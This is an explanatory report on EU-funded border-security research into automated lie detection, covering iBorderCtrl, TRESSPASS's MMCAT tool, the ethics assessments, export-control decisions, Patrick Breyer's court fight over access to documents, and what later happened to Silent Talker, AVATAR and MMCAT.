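Within that limit, the protection was thorough. The partners invented identities for the people who played travellers, with passport data, professions, reasons for travel and social media accounts. They recorded real people only with their consent, and only for the video tracking, the mask sensor and the interview tool MMCAT, which could not work without such recordings.

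Before the pilots, the Freiburg team also gave the organisers a checklist of likely mistakes. Border guards might think taking part was one of their duties. The consent forms might exist only in English, or arrive too late for anyone to think about them. Colleagues might recognise who had given which answer in an anonymous survey, which was a realistic worry because only five officers in the project rated MMCAT.

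Supervision was lighter than it appears from the paperwork. The Freiburg team could not attend the pilots in person because of the pandemic, so they joined remote sessions where possible and judged compliance from the documents and participants' accounts. The ethics board, made up of Orrù and the two outside experts, met twice in the project's last year, for about 75 minutes each time.

The project's ethics team had the most influence when it heard about a problem in time. AlgorithmWatch quotes an earlier ethics report on the footage, filmed without consent, that VicarVision first offered for the video tracking tool. The six collections came from several countries, including China and the United States, and each showed between 72 and more than 9,000 people. VicarVision finished its data protection assessment too late for the EU's ethics check in October 2019, so the outside reviewers never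 saw the problem. The project's own team did, and its objections led to the footage being replaced.

The team also kept out data from an earlier project called Seamless Flow, which included biometric data and involved an airline from Hong Kong. It was unclear whether the people in those records had agreed to further use. The ethics team objected to the American trial videos because witnesses and defendants were clearly recognisable in them, but MMCAT's developers had finished using the videos by the time the team discussed them.

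### How TRESSPASS assessed its own tools

On 30 November 2021, the last day of the project, Orrù and Grzondziel completed two further reports on what the tools might do in real use. In TRESSPASS's *Updated framework for assessing direct ethical, legal and societal impact* (2021), they examined the components one by one. They followed the guidelines of an expert group that the Commission had set up on trustworthy AI, which the project's reviewers had urged them to use. They rated each problem as moderate, high or severe, and found severe problems in seven of the eight components or pairs of components:

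| Component | Purpose | Readiness level | Severe problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration app | Collects travellers' details before the trip | 7 | Discrimination, accuracy, transparency, privacy, effect on society |
| Database link | Checks existing border and police databases | 6 | Discrimination, accuracy, transparency |
| Web Intelligence | Searches social media and the web | 6 | Discrimination, transparency, privacy, effect on society, children's rights |
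| Video tracking and movement analysis | Looks for unusual ways of walking | 5 | Discrimination, accuracy, transparency, privacy, effect on society |
| Mask sensor | Finds masks by body heat | 7 | Transparency |
| Luggage tracking | Follows travellers and their bags | 7 | Discrimination, accuracy, transparency, privacy |
| Goods scanner | Finds illegal goods in trucks by X-ray | 9 | None |
| MMCAT | Helps a guard to judge an interview | 6 | Discrimination, accuracy, transparency, privacy, effect on society |

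A tool's technical readiness did not indicate its ethical risk. The registration app and the mask sensor had both reached readiness level 7, but the app had severe problems in five areas and the sensor in only one. That problem, the secrecy of the risk indicators, was also severe in nearly all the other tools.

In discussing MMCAT, Orrù and Grzondziel noted that psychologists question whether it is scientifically sound to tell truth from lies by bodily reactions. These reactions give only weak signs of honesty or criminal intent, and may depend on a traveller's character, opinions or attitude to the police. The tool could stigmatise people whose reactions differ from what its makers consider normal, and could reveal anxiety or heart problems. Guards might rely on it too much, or feel they had to justify ignoring it.

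Their remedies included keeping children out of these interviews, telling travellers how the system works, and letting outsiders audit it. They also wanted mandatory statistics on false positives and false negatives, which were missing from the pilots. They made this recommendation in the final report, after the pilots had ended, and the project had no later stage in which the developers could have acted on it.

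One proposed safeguard also looks doubtful. The ethics team responded to the concern about health information by saying that MMCAT "does and should establish" a personal baseline, but TNO later acknowledged that the developers had chosen the indicators without one. An ethics team that depends on developers for technical facts can hardly check all of them.

TRESSPASS's *Ethical Guidelines for Decision Makers* (2021), by Orrù and Grzondziel, examines the whole concept of sorting travellers by risk. The partners hoped to give most travellers lighter checks, but existing law did not allow border guards to go below the current level, and many travellers face little more than a passport check anyway. Everybody would give up more personal data before and during the journey in return for a benefit that might never arrive. An earlier TRESSPASS report on types of ethical problem had already stated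 that the legal framework for border checks did not permit a risk-based approach.

The guidelines require compatibility with EU law, effective protection of fundamental rights, and independent oversight before any use. The team also advised governments to verify that the system works, consider keeping it out of migration control, and look at reducing travel as an alternative. This was harsh advice for a project that had spent more than three years building the system, and it was addressed to officials who were, in the team's words, "already convinced" of the concept's advantages.

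In a joint opinion attached to the guidelines, Porcedda and Markellou wrote that TRESSPASS arguably met the criteria for ethical research. They added that this finding was "independent of the question as to whether the TRESSPASS system should be adopted". They thought that the promised benefits were poorly supported, and warned that governments rarely dismantle such systems once they exist. An ethics clearance tells an authority that wants to buy a tool that the research volunteers were treated properly, but the authority needs separate evidence for any other claim about the tool.

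### Misuse and export control

The ethics team also worried about who might get hold of the technology. It pointed out that authoritarian movements had grown stronger within the EU, and that police and border authorities already violated migrants' rights. Better surveillance tools would therefore probably create more opportunities for abuse, even if the law introducing them contained good safeguards. As a precedent, the team cited a German institute for sexual research whose records the Nazis seized and are thought to have used to hunt down gay people.

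Sales outside the EU were the more practical problem. The project's technical manager suggested a list of components that the partners would promise not to sell to illiberal countries, and named MMCAT as a candidate. VicarVision made this promise for the video tracking tool. At the second project review, the EU's reviewers recommended consulting the national authorities that license exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses.

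In their answer, the partners agreed that a component needed export authorisation only if it reached readiness level 7 or higher by the end of the project. They also compared the components with a proposed EU rule on surveillance exports, which was mainly about intercepting communications and monitoring internet use. Only Web Intelligence seemed to fit the rule, and it had reached level 6, so they decided that no consultation was necessary. The report records the reviewers' recommendation to get an authority's opinion as resolved, although the partners had relied on their own. According to the report, TNO's internal procedures require it to consult the Dutch customs authority whenever it starts a new security project, but not all the partners have such a rule.

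TNO's simpler account is that the partners judged MMCAT too immature for export control. That is consistent with its level 6, though the project rated its video tracking tools as less mature, at level 5. MMCAT also did not meet the other test, because it films a face in an interview room and intercepts nothing. TNO says the remaining risk of misuse was partly accepted and partly passed on to policymakers, whom the project had informed through its reports.

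A maturity threshold avoids needless export licensing for products nobody can buy yet. But it works badly for tools of doubtful validity, because a government can use even an inaccurate lie detector as a pretext for detaining people. By the time MMCAT reached the market, the project's ethics team and reviewers would no longer be involved, and responsibility would lie with the seller and any national authority that noticed the sale.

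### Does ethics work change projects or excuse them?

Critics of ethics review argue that it makes questionable projects look respectable. Its defenders reply that ethicists inside a consortium can change a design before outsiders hear of it. The records of iBorderCtrl and TRESSPASS contain evidence for both views.

The Commission's defence of iBorderCtrl supports the critics. According to Breyer, it cited an independent external ethics evaluation but refused to release it, so the public could not read the document meant to reassure them. In a smaller example, the minutes of a TRESSPASS ethics board meeting record a suggestion from the EU's review that the partners consider "ethics quality management" to address public concern in the press. The suggestion treats ethics partly as a matter of reputation.

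The TRESSPASS reports are hard to dismiss as whitewash, however, because they describe severe problems in nearly every component and state that the legal basis was missing. The team behind them also stopped the use of footage of people who had not consented, and kept real travellers' records out of the pilots. Orrù and Grzondziel report that some partners accepted the alternatives to real data only after long negotiations, and that the documentation sometimes seemed an excessive burden. They add that developers and authorities became more aware of ethical questions during the project.

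All of these changes concerned how the partners did the research. The idea behind MMCAT, that a camera can help a guard spot lies, did not change during the project. Keeping MMCAT away from irregular migration limited whom it might harm, but did not reduce how often it would be wrong.

TNO makes the best case for studying such tools within EU projects. It argues that the possibility of misuse is not in itself a reason to avoid research, because research can identify risks and ways to control them. Including MMCAT in an EU project meant that ethicists examined it within relatively strong guardrails, which a private developer might not have. TNO also gives the unknown consequences of a new technology as a reason to try MMCAT in pilots. The argument is sound in principle, but pilots that asked only for officers' opinions of the tool could not reveal its consequences for travellers.

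Breyer wants the ethical questions asked much earlier, with the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency investigating the likely impact of a research aim before the Commission invites applications. This could have made a difference for TRESSPASS, because the call itself asked for risk-based screening and the agency could have pointed out that border law did not allow lighter checks. It would not have caught iBorderCtrl's lie detector, which the applicants added to a call that never mentioned one. In a case like that, reviewers would have to examine each component of the proposal and make the grant conditional on a proper test.

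## What the public may learn about a project

The iBorderCtrl partners wrote about false positives, discrimination and the missing legal basis, but most of their conclusions are still secret. Patrick Breyer spent almost five years trying to get their reports released. His lawsuit against REA also revealed how the funder and the partners decide what to keep from the public.

### Public by default, or confidential

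When the partners and REA signed a Horizon 2020 grant agreement, they settled which reports would be public. An annex gave each deliverable a status, which they could change only by amending the agreement. *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the Italian text of the EU General Court's judgment in Breyer's case, describes the system. Almost all the reports Breyer wanted were marked "confidential, only for members of the consortium", which also let Commission and REA staff read them. The duty of confidentiality lasted until four years after the project's planned end.

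The public could see the following without asking:

- the project's entry on CORDIS, with its partners and budget
- summaries that the partners wrote for publication and REA approved
- deliverables with public status, such as iBorderCtrl's yearly communication reports
- peer-reviewed articles about the results, which had to be free to read

The partners also had a general duty to spread their results, with exceptions for intellectual property, security and other legitimate interests. They had wide freedom to choose what to put in a summary.

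Under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents, anyone who lives in the EU can ask for more documents without giving a reason. An EU body may refuse if disclosure would harm somebody's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in it. The law covers only documents that an EU body holds, so it can't be used to obtain a lie detector's software and training videos if the project partners never handed them over.

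### Breyer's request and REA's refusal

On 5 November 2018, Breyer asked the Commission for the papers on iBorderCtrl's approval and for the reports the partners had written during the project. The Commission passed the request to REA, which refused most of it on 23 November. Breyer asked for a review and agreed that REA could black out people's names. In its final decision, on 17 January 2019, REA released parts of three reports and withheld eleven completely. It did not mention the approval papers.

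REA argued that disclosure could harm the partners' commercial interests because competitors could learn the partners' weak points before bidding against them, copy their methods and use their know-how in patent applications. It said that investors might also lose interest, and that disclosure could damage the reputation of the partners and of people connected with them.

Breyer sued in March 2019. According to Breyer, REA's lawyer told the judges that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary", because research does not yet involve using the technology.

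### The 2021 judgment

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, made REA hand over the complete reports and reviewed them without showing them to Breyer. On 15 December 2021, it annulled part of REA's decision.

REA had argued that researchers would be less willing to join projects if outsiders could obtain confidential reports. The judges replied that the exceptions in the access law already protect legitimate interests. They treated the confidential label as a sign that a report might be sensitive, but REA still had to examine each report and release whatever did no commercial harm. They reached the following results:

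| Documents | REA in January 2019 | General Court in December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the project | Overlooked | REA must decide on them |
| Ethics and legal reports | Refused | General accounts of law and policy not protected; assessments of the system protected |
| Appointment of the ethics adviser | Refused | Refusal annulled |
| Requirements and system design | Refused | Border procedures and overviews of existing technology not protected; the design protected |
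| Data collection devices | Partly released | Descriptions of products on the market not protected; the partners' recommendations protected |
| Two communication plans | Partly released | Most promotion not protected; strategy towards business partners protected |
| Quality management plan | Refused | Refusal upheld |
| Four progress and annual reports | Refused | Refusal upheld |

The judges left REA to choose the exact passages to release. REA had been careless with some documents. It had withheld the ethics adviser's file because it supposedly contained assessments of the technology, but the file consisted of a CV and a letter accepting the job. REA had also claimed that the ethics reports could damage the partners' reputation. The judges answered that public information about iBorderCtrl already showed that it raised ethical and legal concerns, so the existence of those concerns was not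 a trade secret.

The last two rows matter most to anyone who wants to know whether the lie detector worked. The quality plan set out the criteria for judging the results, and the partners measured their technical results against performance indicators in the progress reports. REA argued that competitors could learn from these reports which steps had proved unnecessary and develop similar technology faster and more cheaply. The judges agreed that everything in them was know-how with commercial value. By this reasoning, a failed experiment can also be a commercial secret, although other researchers and possible buyers would benefit a lot from knowing about it.

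Breyer had also argued that the public interest outweighed the partners' commercial interests. He said that the public had paid for the whole project, that scientists needed to test its claims, that its technology threatened fundamental rights, and that parliaments would have to decide whether to make its use legal. The judges accepted that the public has an interest in an informed debate about whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money. But they thought the results that Horizon 2020 projects must publish could inform that debate, and that Breyer had not shown these publication rules to be inadequate. They added that iBorderCtrl was only testing technologies, and that Breyer did not claim the project had violated the rights of people in its pilots.

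This reasoning is weak where it assumes that published results will contain what a debate needs. The court was reviewing a refusal from January 2019, when iBorderCtrl still had more than seven months to run. The summary the partners eventually published does not include how often the lie detector was wrong.

After the judgment, Breyer received many documents with considerable passages blacked out. By his account, the public can now read general discussion of the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology, but not the partners' findings on their own system. He also writes that the EU refuses to release the scientific evaluation of the proposal, which the Commission had cited in the project's defence.

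### The 2023 appeal

Breyer appealed in February 2022. According to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt, he no longer disputed that the remaining passages were commercially sensitive and argued only that the public interest in them outweighed that sensitivity. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023, so it did not order any further release.

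The Court of Justice agreed that public funding for a new technology can create a genuine public interest in the documents, but found that interest too general to override commercial interests. According to *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition*, a statement by the freedom of expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, Breyer would have had to show that the need for transparency was "particularly pressing".

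The higher court also found two mistakes in the 2021 judgment:

- The General Court had counted the access that EU institutions and governments have to project results as a safeguard for the public. But they must keep what they learn confidential, so their access does not inform anyone else.
- It had relied on the partners' duty to respect fundamental rights. But a duty is not evidence that the partners fulfilled it, and it cannot justify withholding documents that would allow people to check.

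Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the General Court had included both points only for completeness. Their correction may still help the next person who asks for project reports, since an agency can no longer rely on either argument. De Bandt calls the judgment a first step towards recognising an overriding public interest in such cases.

In his press release *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Patrick Breyer draws three principles from the ruling: only the tools and technologies developed in a project can count as trade secrets, results are not automatically secret, and the public can request documents while a project is still running. He also published the released documents on his website.

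ARTICLE 19 objects that people should be able to debate a technology like this from the start of the research. *Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*, a law article, criticises the EU courts more broadly for in effect leaving unelected officials to decide when the public interest prevails. But in a later case, decided in March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled for two organisations that wanted technical standards the Commission had refused to release, as Agence Europe's *European harmonised technical standards on toy safety must be accessible to public* reports. LexisNexis's *CJEU: Overriding public interest requires disclosure* (2024) explains that the public interest is clear when such standards are mandatory or when products that meet them are presumed to be safe. Research reports have no such legal force, so the ruling would probably not have helped Breyer.

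A new request might be more successful than his. The partners' duty of confidentiality, counted from the project's start in September 2016, expired at the end of August 2023, a week before the final judgment. According to the General Court, an agency must reconsider a refusal if the legal or factual situation has since changed. REA could still refuse on commercial grounds, but the age of the technology and the end of the confidentiality duty would weaken its case.

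### The passages under the black bars

REA released iBorderCtrl's 2017 communication plan with some passages blacked out. In March 2021, Breyer told the General Court that he had made the hidden text legible himself. He also put the full plan on his website, so readers can check whether REA had good reasons for hiding those passages, which is seldom possible with a censored document.

Besides the plan to lobby for new law, the hidden passages showed that the coordinator, European Dynamics, had presented the project at Frontex in Warsaw. Other partners intended to show their modules to national border authorities and at further Frontex workshops. The partners wanted the system to become the basis for "many other applications for other target groups", including uses outside border control. They did not expect the public to agree about the system, and they worried that a controversial debate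 could "hamper the implementation of policies required for iBorderCtrl".

None of this proves that Frontex wanted to buy the lie detector, since researchers routinely present their work to possible users.

REA told the court that it had blacked out only details of the partners' relations with particular commercial or academic partners, whom competitors might contact. The judges read the passages and found that most served the same purpose as the parts REA had released, which was to spread information about the project as widely as possible. REA had not explained why they were more sensitive. The agency had therefore hidden far more than the law allowed in the one document where outsiders can compare the redactions with the text beneath them. One document is a small sample, but the judges also found excessive secrecy in most of the others they examined.

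The General Court criticised Breyer for not waiting for its ruling and ordered him to pay the costs of that filing and of REA's reply to it. He also paid half of his remaining costs, and REA paid the other half as well as its own remaining costs.

### What journalists got when they asked

The Dutch investigative journalism platform Investico took a broader approach in its 2026 investigation. Its journalists used Open Security Data Europe, a website on EU security funding, to find projects with Dutch partners, then read the descriptions and picked out 33 on borders and migration. Horizon had paid for most of them. For each project, the journalists tried to establish the legal basis, the scientific basis, the ethics checks, the technology, the role of AI and the risk indicators, which are the characteristics or behaviour that make a system treat a traveller as suspicious.

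Investico relied mainly on CORDIS and interviews with researchers. The published documents almost never listed specific risk indicators, so Investico asked the Commission and the coordinators of five projects (Asgard, Sunny, Compass2020, TRESSPASS and I-Seamore) for the indicators, the algorithms and the methods of profiling, classifying and scoring people. Among the coordinators, only I-Seamore's replied, declining for security reasons. The Commission did not answer the question.

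Five projects are too few to show how secretive the whole programme is, and a failure to reply is not always a refusal. TRESSPASS, for example, had ended in 2021, and its coordinator may have had no staff left on the project. The access law binds EU bodies, so the companies and institutes in a consortium have no duty under it to answer. The Commission has less of an excuse, since it pays for the research and defends it in public.

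### Project websites

Even published information can become unavailable. The technology blog Techdirt covered the 2023 judgment in *EU-Funded ‘Automated Deception Detection’ Border Security Project Concludes*. It later added a note that the iBorderCtrl website has disappeared, and the article's links now lead to an archived copy.

The site's answers to frequently asked questions had included one of the project's clearest public admissions. The partners wrote that the lie detector could not be fully accurate, so some truthful people would appear deceptive and some criminals truthful. People wrongly flagged, they added, might then face prejudice from a real border guard. Websites of finished projects often lapse because nobody pays to keep them up, so the site's disappearance is not evidence of concealment. But the General Court had treated information on the site as public knowledge, and readers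 can now find that information only if they know an archived copy exists.

The public record of TRESSPASS is better. Anyone can read the partners' pilot report and the ethics team's criticism of the project's tools. Frontex (2026) has also published a report on its 2025 research activities without being sued for it.

### Trade secrets, evasion and error rates

Some secrecy is reasonable. A company that has spent years on a document scanner would hesitate to bring it into a consortium if a rival could get the design by writing to REA. It would also want to keep its prices and its talks with customers private.

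A competitor who learns that a lie detector wrongly flags 24 of every 100 truthful people is no closer to building one. Publishing this error rate could hurt sales, but a border authority needs to know it before buying. O'Shea and colleagues had already described their networks, and how accurate the networks were, in a scientific article, and the university's scientists held a patent. Breyer argued in court that because of such patents, disclosure would not reduce the value of the inventions. The judges answered that partners can have legitimate commercial interests even in patented technology. Their argument is fair for designs but much weaker for test results.

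The withheld iBorderCtrl reports probably contain no error rate from the pilots either, since the Commission later conceded that the project had not evaluated one. If the progress reports had been public, outside scientists might have noticed the gap while the partners could still add a proper test.

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for risk indicators. Suppose a system raises a traveller's risk rating for buying a one-way ticket in cash. A smuggler who knows this will buy a return ticket by card, and the indicator will catch mostly harmless people. But a coordinator could disclose what kinds of data a system uses, such as nationality or travel history, without revealing the exact combinations that trigger a search. That would be enough for outsiders to ask whether the system discriminates. Secrecy about police AI also extends beyond research. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive security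 AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* makes a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act.

Publishing a tool's error rates would do little to help smugglers. They cannot learn how to pass from the share of honest travellers it flags. A high share of missed liars might encourage them, but an authority should not be relying on a tool that misses so many.

Independent testers could examine the details that have to stay secret. The Horizon 2020 rules already gave EU bodies and governments a right to see project results in confidence for public policy purposes. One of them could commission a test on those terms and publish the error rates while keeping the design and the indicators confidential.

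## What became of the lie detection projects

There is no evidence that a border authority or police force ever put iBorderCtrl's lie detector, AVATAR or MMCAT into service. The evidence against adoption is strongest for MMCAT, because both of its developers say they have stopped work on it. Private companies took over the other two and do not have to publish customer lists.

| Tool | Last dated border trial | What happened afterwards | What is still unknown |
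|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Talker, the basis of iBorderCtrl's lie detector | 2019, in Hungary, Latvia and Greece | Its developers offered it to businesses | Whether it has ever had a paying customer |
| AVATAR | 2013, in Romania | A start-up company licensed it in 2018 | Whether the company has sold any |
| MMCAT | 2021, in Poland and Greece | Its developers dropped it | How often it was wrong |

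### How the Commission's account of iBorderCtrl changed

The Commission promoted iBorderCtrl as a "success story" in October 2018, when the project announced its public pilot. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) quotes the press release, which described the software as analysing travellers' "micro-gestures" to work out whether they were lying. The Commission expected it to make land borders more efficient and secure, and to help prevent crime and terrorism.

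Seventeen months later, the Commission told the European Parliament that the project had never included plans to pilot or deploy a working system. By then the grant had ended, Breyer was suing for the documents, and a journalist had reported that the software misjudged her honest answers. The first statement may have been careless rather than a sign of secret plans, since press offices often oversell research. But a border authority that read that statement in 2018 would have concluded that the lie detector worked.

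In the same 2020 answer, Johansson told Parliament that "a careful assessment of outputs will always be needed" before anyone puts a research result into use, and that it would consider the technology's impact on society. She did not say who would carry out the assessment. It could not have stopped the developers from selling the lie detector privately, because they owned the rights to it.

The partners had hoped to turn their work into products and planned to lobby for the laws they needed. The complete system apparently went no further than its pilots, but the lie detector already had its own company. TRESSPASS used some of iBorderCtrl's results but tested a different interview tool.

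### Silent Talker

Silent Talker began with market research. A marketing company asked Zuhair Bandar, a computer scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University, for a device with a button that customers could press to show whether they liked a product. Bandar thought a computer could read the answer from their faces. Janet Rothwell built the first lie-detecting version for her doctorate in the early 2000s.

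Rothwell told MIT Technology Review that the system failed completely when a participant wore glasses, and that the lighting in her experiments had always been the same. She thought the university's 2003 press release, which presented the system as a successor to the polygraph, came too early. She left in 2006 and was working in a hospital when interviewed. She was recalling events from more than a decade before, but she knew the early system well and had no commercial interest in it.

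Britain's company register lists two companies called Silent Talker Limited. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for SILENT TALKER LIMITED (04204142)*, the first dates from April 2001, took the name in June 2004 and had its address at the university's legal department. Its registered business was "non-trading company", so it probably never sold anything, and it ceased to exist in May 2013.

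The developers looked for customers. They approached police forces around Manchester and Liverpool and said in 2003 that they wanted to try the system in real interviews. In 2013 James O'Shea, by then one of its main developers, suggested using it to protect troops abroad from attacks by local allies. There is no record that any of this led to a contract.

MIT Technology Review traces Silent Talker's place in the EU border project iBorderCtrl to a 2012 study from a health project in Tanzania. The developers filmed 80 women taking online courses on HIV treatment and condom use, and the software predicted from their faces who would pass a short test. It was right 80% of the time, but that figure means little without the pass rate. If 64 of the 80 women passed, predicting a pass for everybody would have been just as accurate. In 2015 Athos Antoniades, one of the organisers of the future consortium,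 emailed O'Shea to ask whether his team wanted to join the bid.

The second company started business in January 2019, while the EU was still paying for the border version. It charged about $10 per minute of video. If each border interview produced two minutes of video, screening a million travellers would cost $20 million, about four times the EU's entire grant for iBorderCtrl. A government would expect a discount, but the price suits customers with fewer and more valuable cases.

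Bandar said in 2020 that the company was in talks with law firms, banks and insurance companies. The university's early announcement had already mentioned banks and insurers as interested parties, so these kinds of customer were still only prospects many years later. Patrick Breyer's *False incrimination and discrimination?* also mentions the talks, but in nearly the same words as MIT Technology Review, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

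Private use could do as much harm as use at a border. If few claimants were dishonest, most of the people an insurer flagged would be honest, as at a border. The company said some of its experiments were commercial and confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it has better figures than those it published.

The company's present state is unclear. In May 2024, Companies House's *Company Overview for SILENT TALKER LIMITED (09533454)* listed seven officers since the company's foundation, of whom five had resigned and two, Bandar and O'Shea, remained as directors. This does not show that the company was trading, since the first Silent Talker Limited stayed on the register for twelve years without trading.

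### AVATAR and the American market

The University of Arizona licensed AVATAR in August 2018 to Discern Science International, a local start-up. Jay Nunamaker, who had led AVATAR's development, was the company's president and chief executive while directing a research centre at the university, according to *UA Licenses Deception-Detecting AVATAR to Startup* (Tumarkin, 2018). The US homeland security and defence departments and the National Science Foundation had funded the kiosk's creation.

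The obvious buyer for AVATAR was US Customs and Border Protection, whose officers had tried it at Nogales. The Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, notes that the Arizona researchers developed the kiosk in collaboration with the agency. The trade news site Verdict, citing the Financial Times, reported that Discern was working to commercialise it for borders and airports.

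None of these accounts mentions a sale. Tech Launch Arizona's *Discern Science International, Inc*, an entry on the university's list of spin-out companies, gives the company's status as "Active", but a company can be active without customers. The entry is undated, and the office that keeps the list also licenses the university's inventions.

There is reason to doubt that AVATAR is in service at a border, because regular use would be hard to keep secret. Every traveller would have to stand in front of the kiosk and answer a virtual officer's questions. Silent Talker would be easier to use secretly, because an insurer or employer can analyse a recorded video interview without the person noticing.

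The US homeland security department also helped fund WeCU, an Israeli start-up whose kiosk was meant to provoke physical reactions in people who were hiding something. The company has since closed.

Lie detectors can stay in use, however, even when the science behind them is doubtful. The polygraph has faced scientific criticism for about a century, yet examiners carry out more than 2.5 million screenings with it a year, and the US justice and defence departments and the CIA use it to screen job applicants. EyeDetect, a newer test from the American company Converus that looks for signs of lying in the eyes, also has some users. In at least one child sexual abuse case, a defendant took it as part of a voluntary evaluation. Converus has pitched the test for people on parole and probation and lobbied the US government to screen refugees with it, though the Policing Project found it unclear whether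 anyone was using it for those purposes.

American public funding for lie detection also continues. According to press reports from September 2026, the Pentagon wants $30.3 million over five years for an AI-enhanced polygraph.

### MMCAT

TNO writes that nobody developed MMCAT further after TRESSPASS or used it for anything else, and that it never scored a real traveller. Tim den Uyl, chief executive of VicarVision, which built MMCAT with TNO, said his company had decided against lie detection and changed its terms of service to forbid it, according to NL Times' *Dutch researchers tested AI lie detection for EU border checks* (2026). "I am very happy that we do not make software for border systems", he added.

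This departs from the project's 2021 exploitation plan, in which the partners expected MMCAT to reach the market in three to four years, or by 2025.

VicarVision still offers FaceReader, the product on which it partly based MMCAT. Its contract bans customers from using FaceReader to judge whether people are lying, but VicarVision can enforce the ban only if it learns of a breach.

TNO has stopped work on the tool, but it describes lie detection as an active field in which it may do research again. It lists questions that would need answers before a tool like MMCAT could become a reality. These include the interview strategies and personal baselines that TRESSPASS did not study, and the privacy protection such a tool would need. TNO deliberately kept the list general because a detailed one could help people with bad intentions build the technology.

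TNO and VicarVision also never published a scientific article on MMCAT. TNO considered one but expected it to add too little to the project's public reports, and it acknowledges that other researchers could therefore make very little use of the technique. After the project's website closed, TNO placed all 25 public reports in its own repository. They contain the guards' opinions and the ethics team's criticism but no measure of how well MMCAT helped anyone to spot a lie, so a future developer could easily repeat the work without knowing whether it had been worthwhile.

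Public criticism of iBorderCtrl seems to have had little to do with the decisions on MMCAT. TNO says it did not let political or media reactions influence these decisions, because that would expose research to hype and political pressure. It adds that the TRESSPASS proposal dates from 2017, before any publicity, and that the first public reports on iBorderCtrl came in 2019 as far as it knows. The 2019 date is too late, because the Commission promoted iBorderCtrl in October 2018 and Dutch members of parliament asked their government about it that year. The proposal did come first, but the partners did most of the work on TRESSPASS after the controversy had started.

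### The 2026 reporting and the question in Parliament

Dutch journalists made MMCAT widely known in June 2026, almost five years after it went out of use. The investigative platform Investico published its findings with the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, the newspaper Trouw and the radio programme Argos. The EU's migration and asylum pact, which set stricter rules for people arriving at the EU's borders, had just taken effect.

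The journalists and TNO disagree about what MMCAT was for. *Confini invalicabili* (van der Borst, El Bouchtili and Salomons, 2026), the Italian version of the De Groene article, describes experiments meant to tell a "lying" migrant from a "good person". TNO says it meant the tool only for serious threats such as terrorism and organised crime, which fits the tool's absence from the Dutch pilot. The reporting does not contradict TNO on what happened later and contains no evidence of use after 2021.

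NL Times also reports that the results on MMCAT's effectiveness remain classified. The pilots did not test its accuracy, though this report could suggest that they did.

Raquel García Hermida-van der Walle, a member of the European Parliament in the liberal Renew Europe group, then put a question to the Commission. She described a tool from TNO and VicarVision that looked at whether people blinked, moved their hands or leaned forwards or backwards, and at how they laughed. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for migration, replied that funding research on such tools "does not imply their deployment". In August, Bonini (2026) reported the exchange in *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut*.

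That is accurate for MMCAT and, as far as anyone has shown, for every other tool in this section. Two other parts of his answer are harder to accept.

Brunner denied that the Commission funds, or has ever funded, projects "specifically developing 'lie detectors'" for border checks. The word "specifically" makes this defensible, because iBorderCtrl and TRESSPASS were both broad projects with an interview tool as one component. But the EU did pay for a lie detector as part of a larger system. The public summary of iBorderCtrl on the Commission's own database mentions "lie detection", and the Commission praised the software in a 2018 press release for working out whether people were lying.

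He also wrote that the research had given "a better understanding of the limitations and reliability of the technologies in question". TRESSPASS did produce useful knowledge about limitations, mainly in its ethics reports. The claim about reliability has less support, because iBorderCtrl's pilots produced no error rate and TRESSPASS's pilots collected officers' opinions of MMCAT. Brunner added that the Commission had drawn policy conclusions, but the published quotations do not include any.

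The press report also has errors. Bonini's headline announces the "debut" of lie detectors for migrants, and the article opens by describing machines supplied to border guards. The exchange he reports supports neither claim, since the only people guards interviewed with MMCAT were volunteers.

García Hermida-van der Walle also placed the tool under Horizon Europe, but TRESSPASS was a Horizon 2020 project that ran from 2018 to November 2021. The mistake matters because it implies that the current programme is paying for lie detection under its newer ethics rules on AI. TNO knows of no Horizon Europe project that has continued work on MMCAT or any other form of lie detection at borders.

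### Later projects that analyse travellers

Current EU border projects concentrate on identifying people. Since April 2026, travellers from outside the EU have had to leave a fingerprint and a photo of their face in a central database, as van der Borst and colleagues report. Tools that recognise people therefore have a use under existing law, whereas a lie detector would need new law. Recognition tools are also easier to test, because researchers know who each volunteer is and can count every wrong match.

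PopEye, which has more than €3 million in EU funding, is meant to recognise people from a distance as they approach a border. The University of Twente, one of its partners, works on three-dimensional face recognition. Researchers in this field also study how people walk, which is less distinctive than a fingerprint but can add to other evidence. Mistaking one person for another can have serious consequences for a traveller, but PopEye, as described, is not meant to judge whether anyone is honest.

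I-Seamore comes a little closer to judging intentions, though at sea and from much further away. TNO, Thales's Dutch branch and 15 other partners want to combine data from drones, satellites, radar and heat cameras so that software can mark a boat as a possible threat before an officer decides what to do. The journalists' article opens with a scenario in which the boat has switched off its position signal. That is weak evidence of bad intentions, but officers can check the suspicion when they reach the boat, whereas they can rarely check a deception score in the same way.

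CarMen is the project that most resembles the older ones. It runs from September 2024 to August 2027 on a Horizon Europe grant, according to Frontex's *CarMen* (2025). Its main purpose is to check travellers without stopping them, by comparing live images of their face, their irises and the area around their eyes with stored pictures. Guards would use fixed or body-worn cameras, and the system would also check people through the windows of slow-moving cars and lorries. Under the heading of fraud, the project is also developing ways to detect "anomalous traveller behaviour" and presentation attacks, in which somebody tries to fool the camera, for instance with a mask.

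How close CarMen comes to lie detection depends on what Frontex means by "anomalous behaviour", which it does not define. If it means that a traveller turns back before the camera or changes places with somebody after the check, a guard can see from the recording whether the software was right. This would be surveillance of movement, closer to the video tracking in TRESSPASS than to MMCAT. If it means signs of nervousness, CarMen would have the same problem as MMCAT, because honest people are nervous at borders too. The first meaning is more likely, because Frontex's description mentions neither lying nor interviews.

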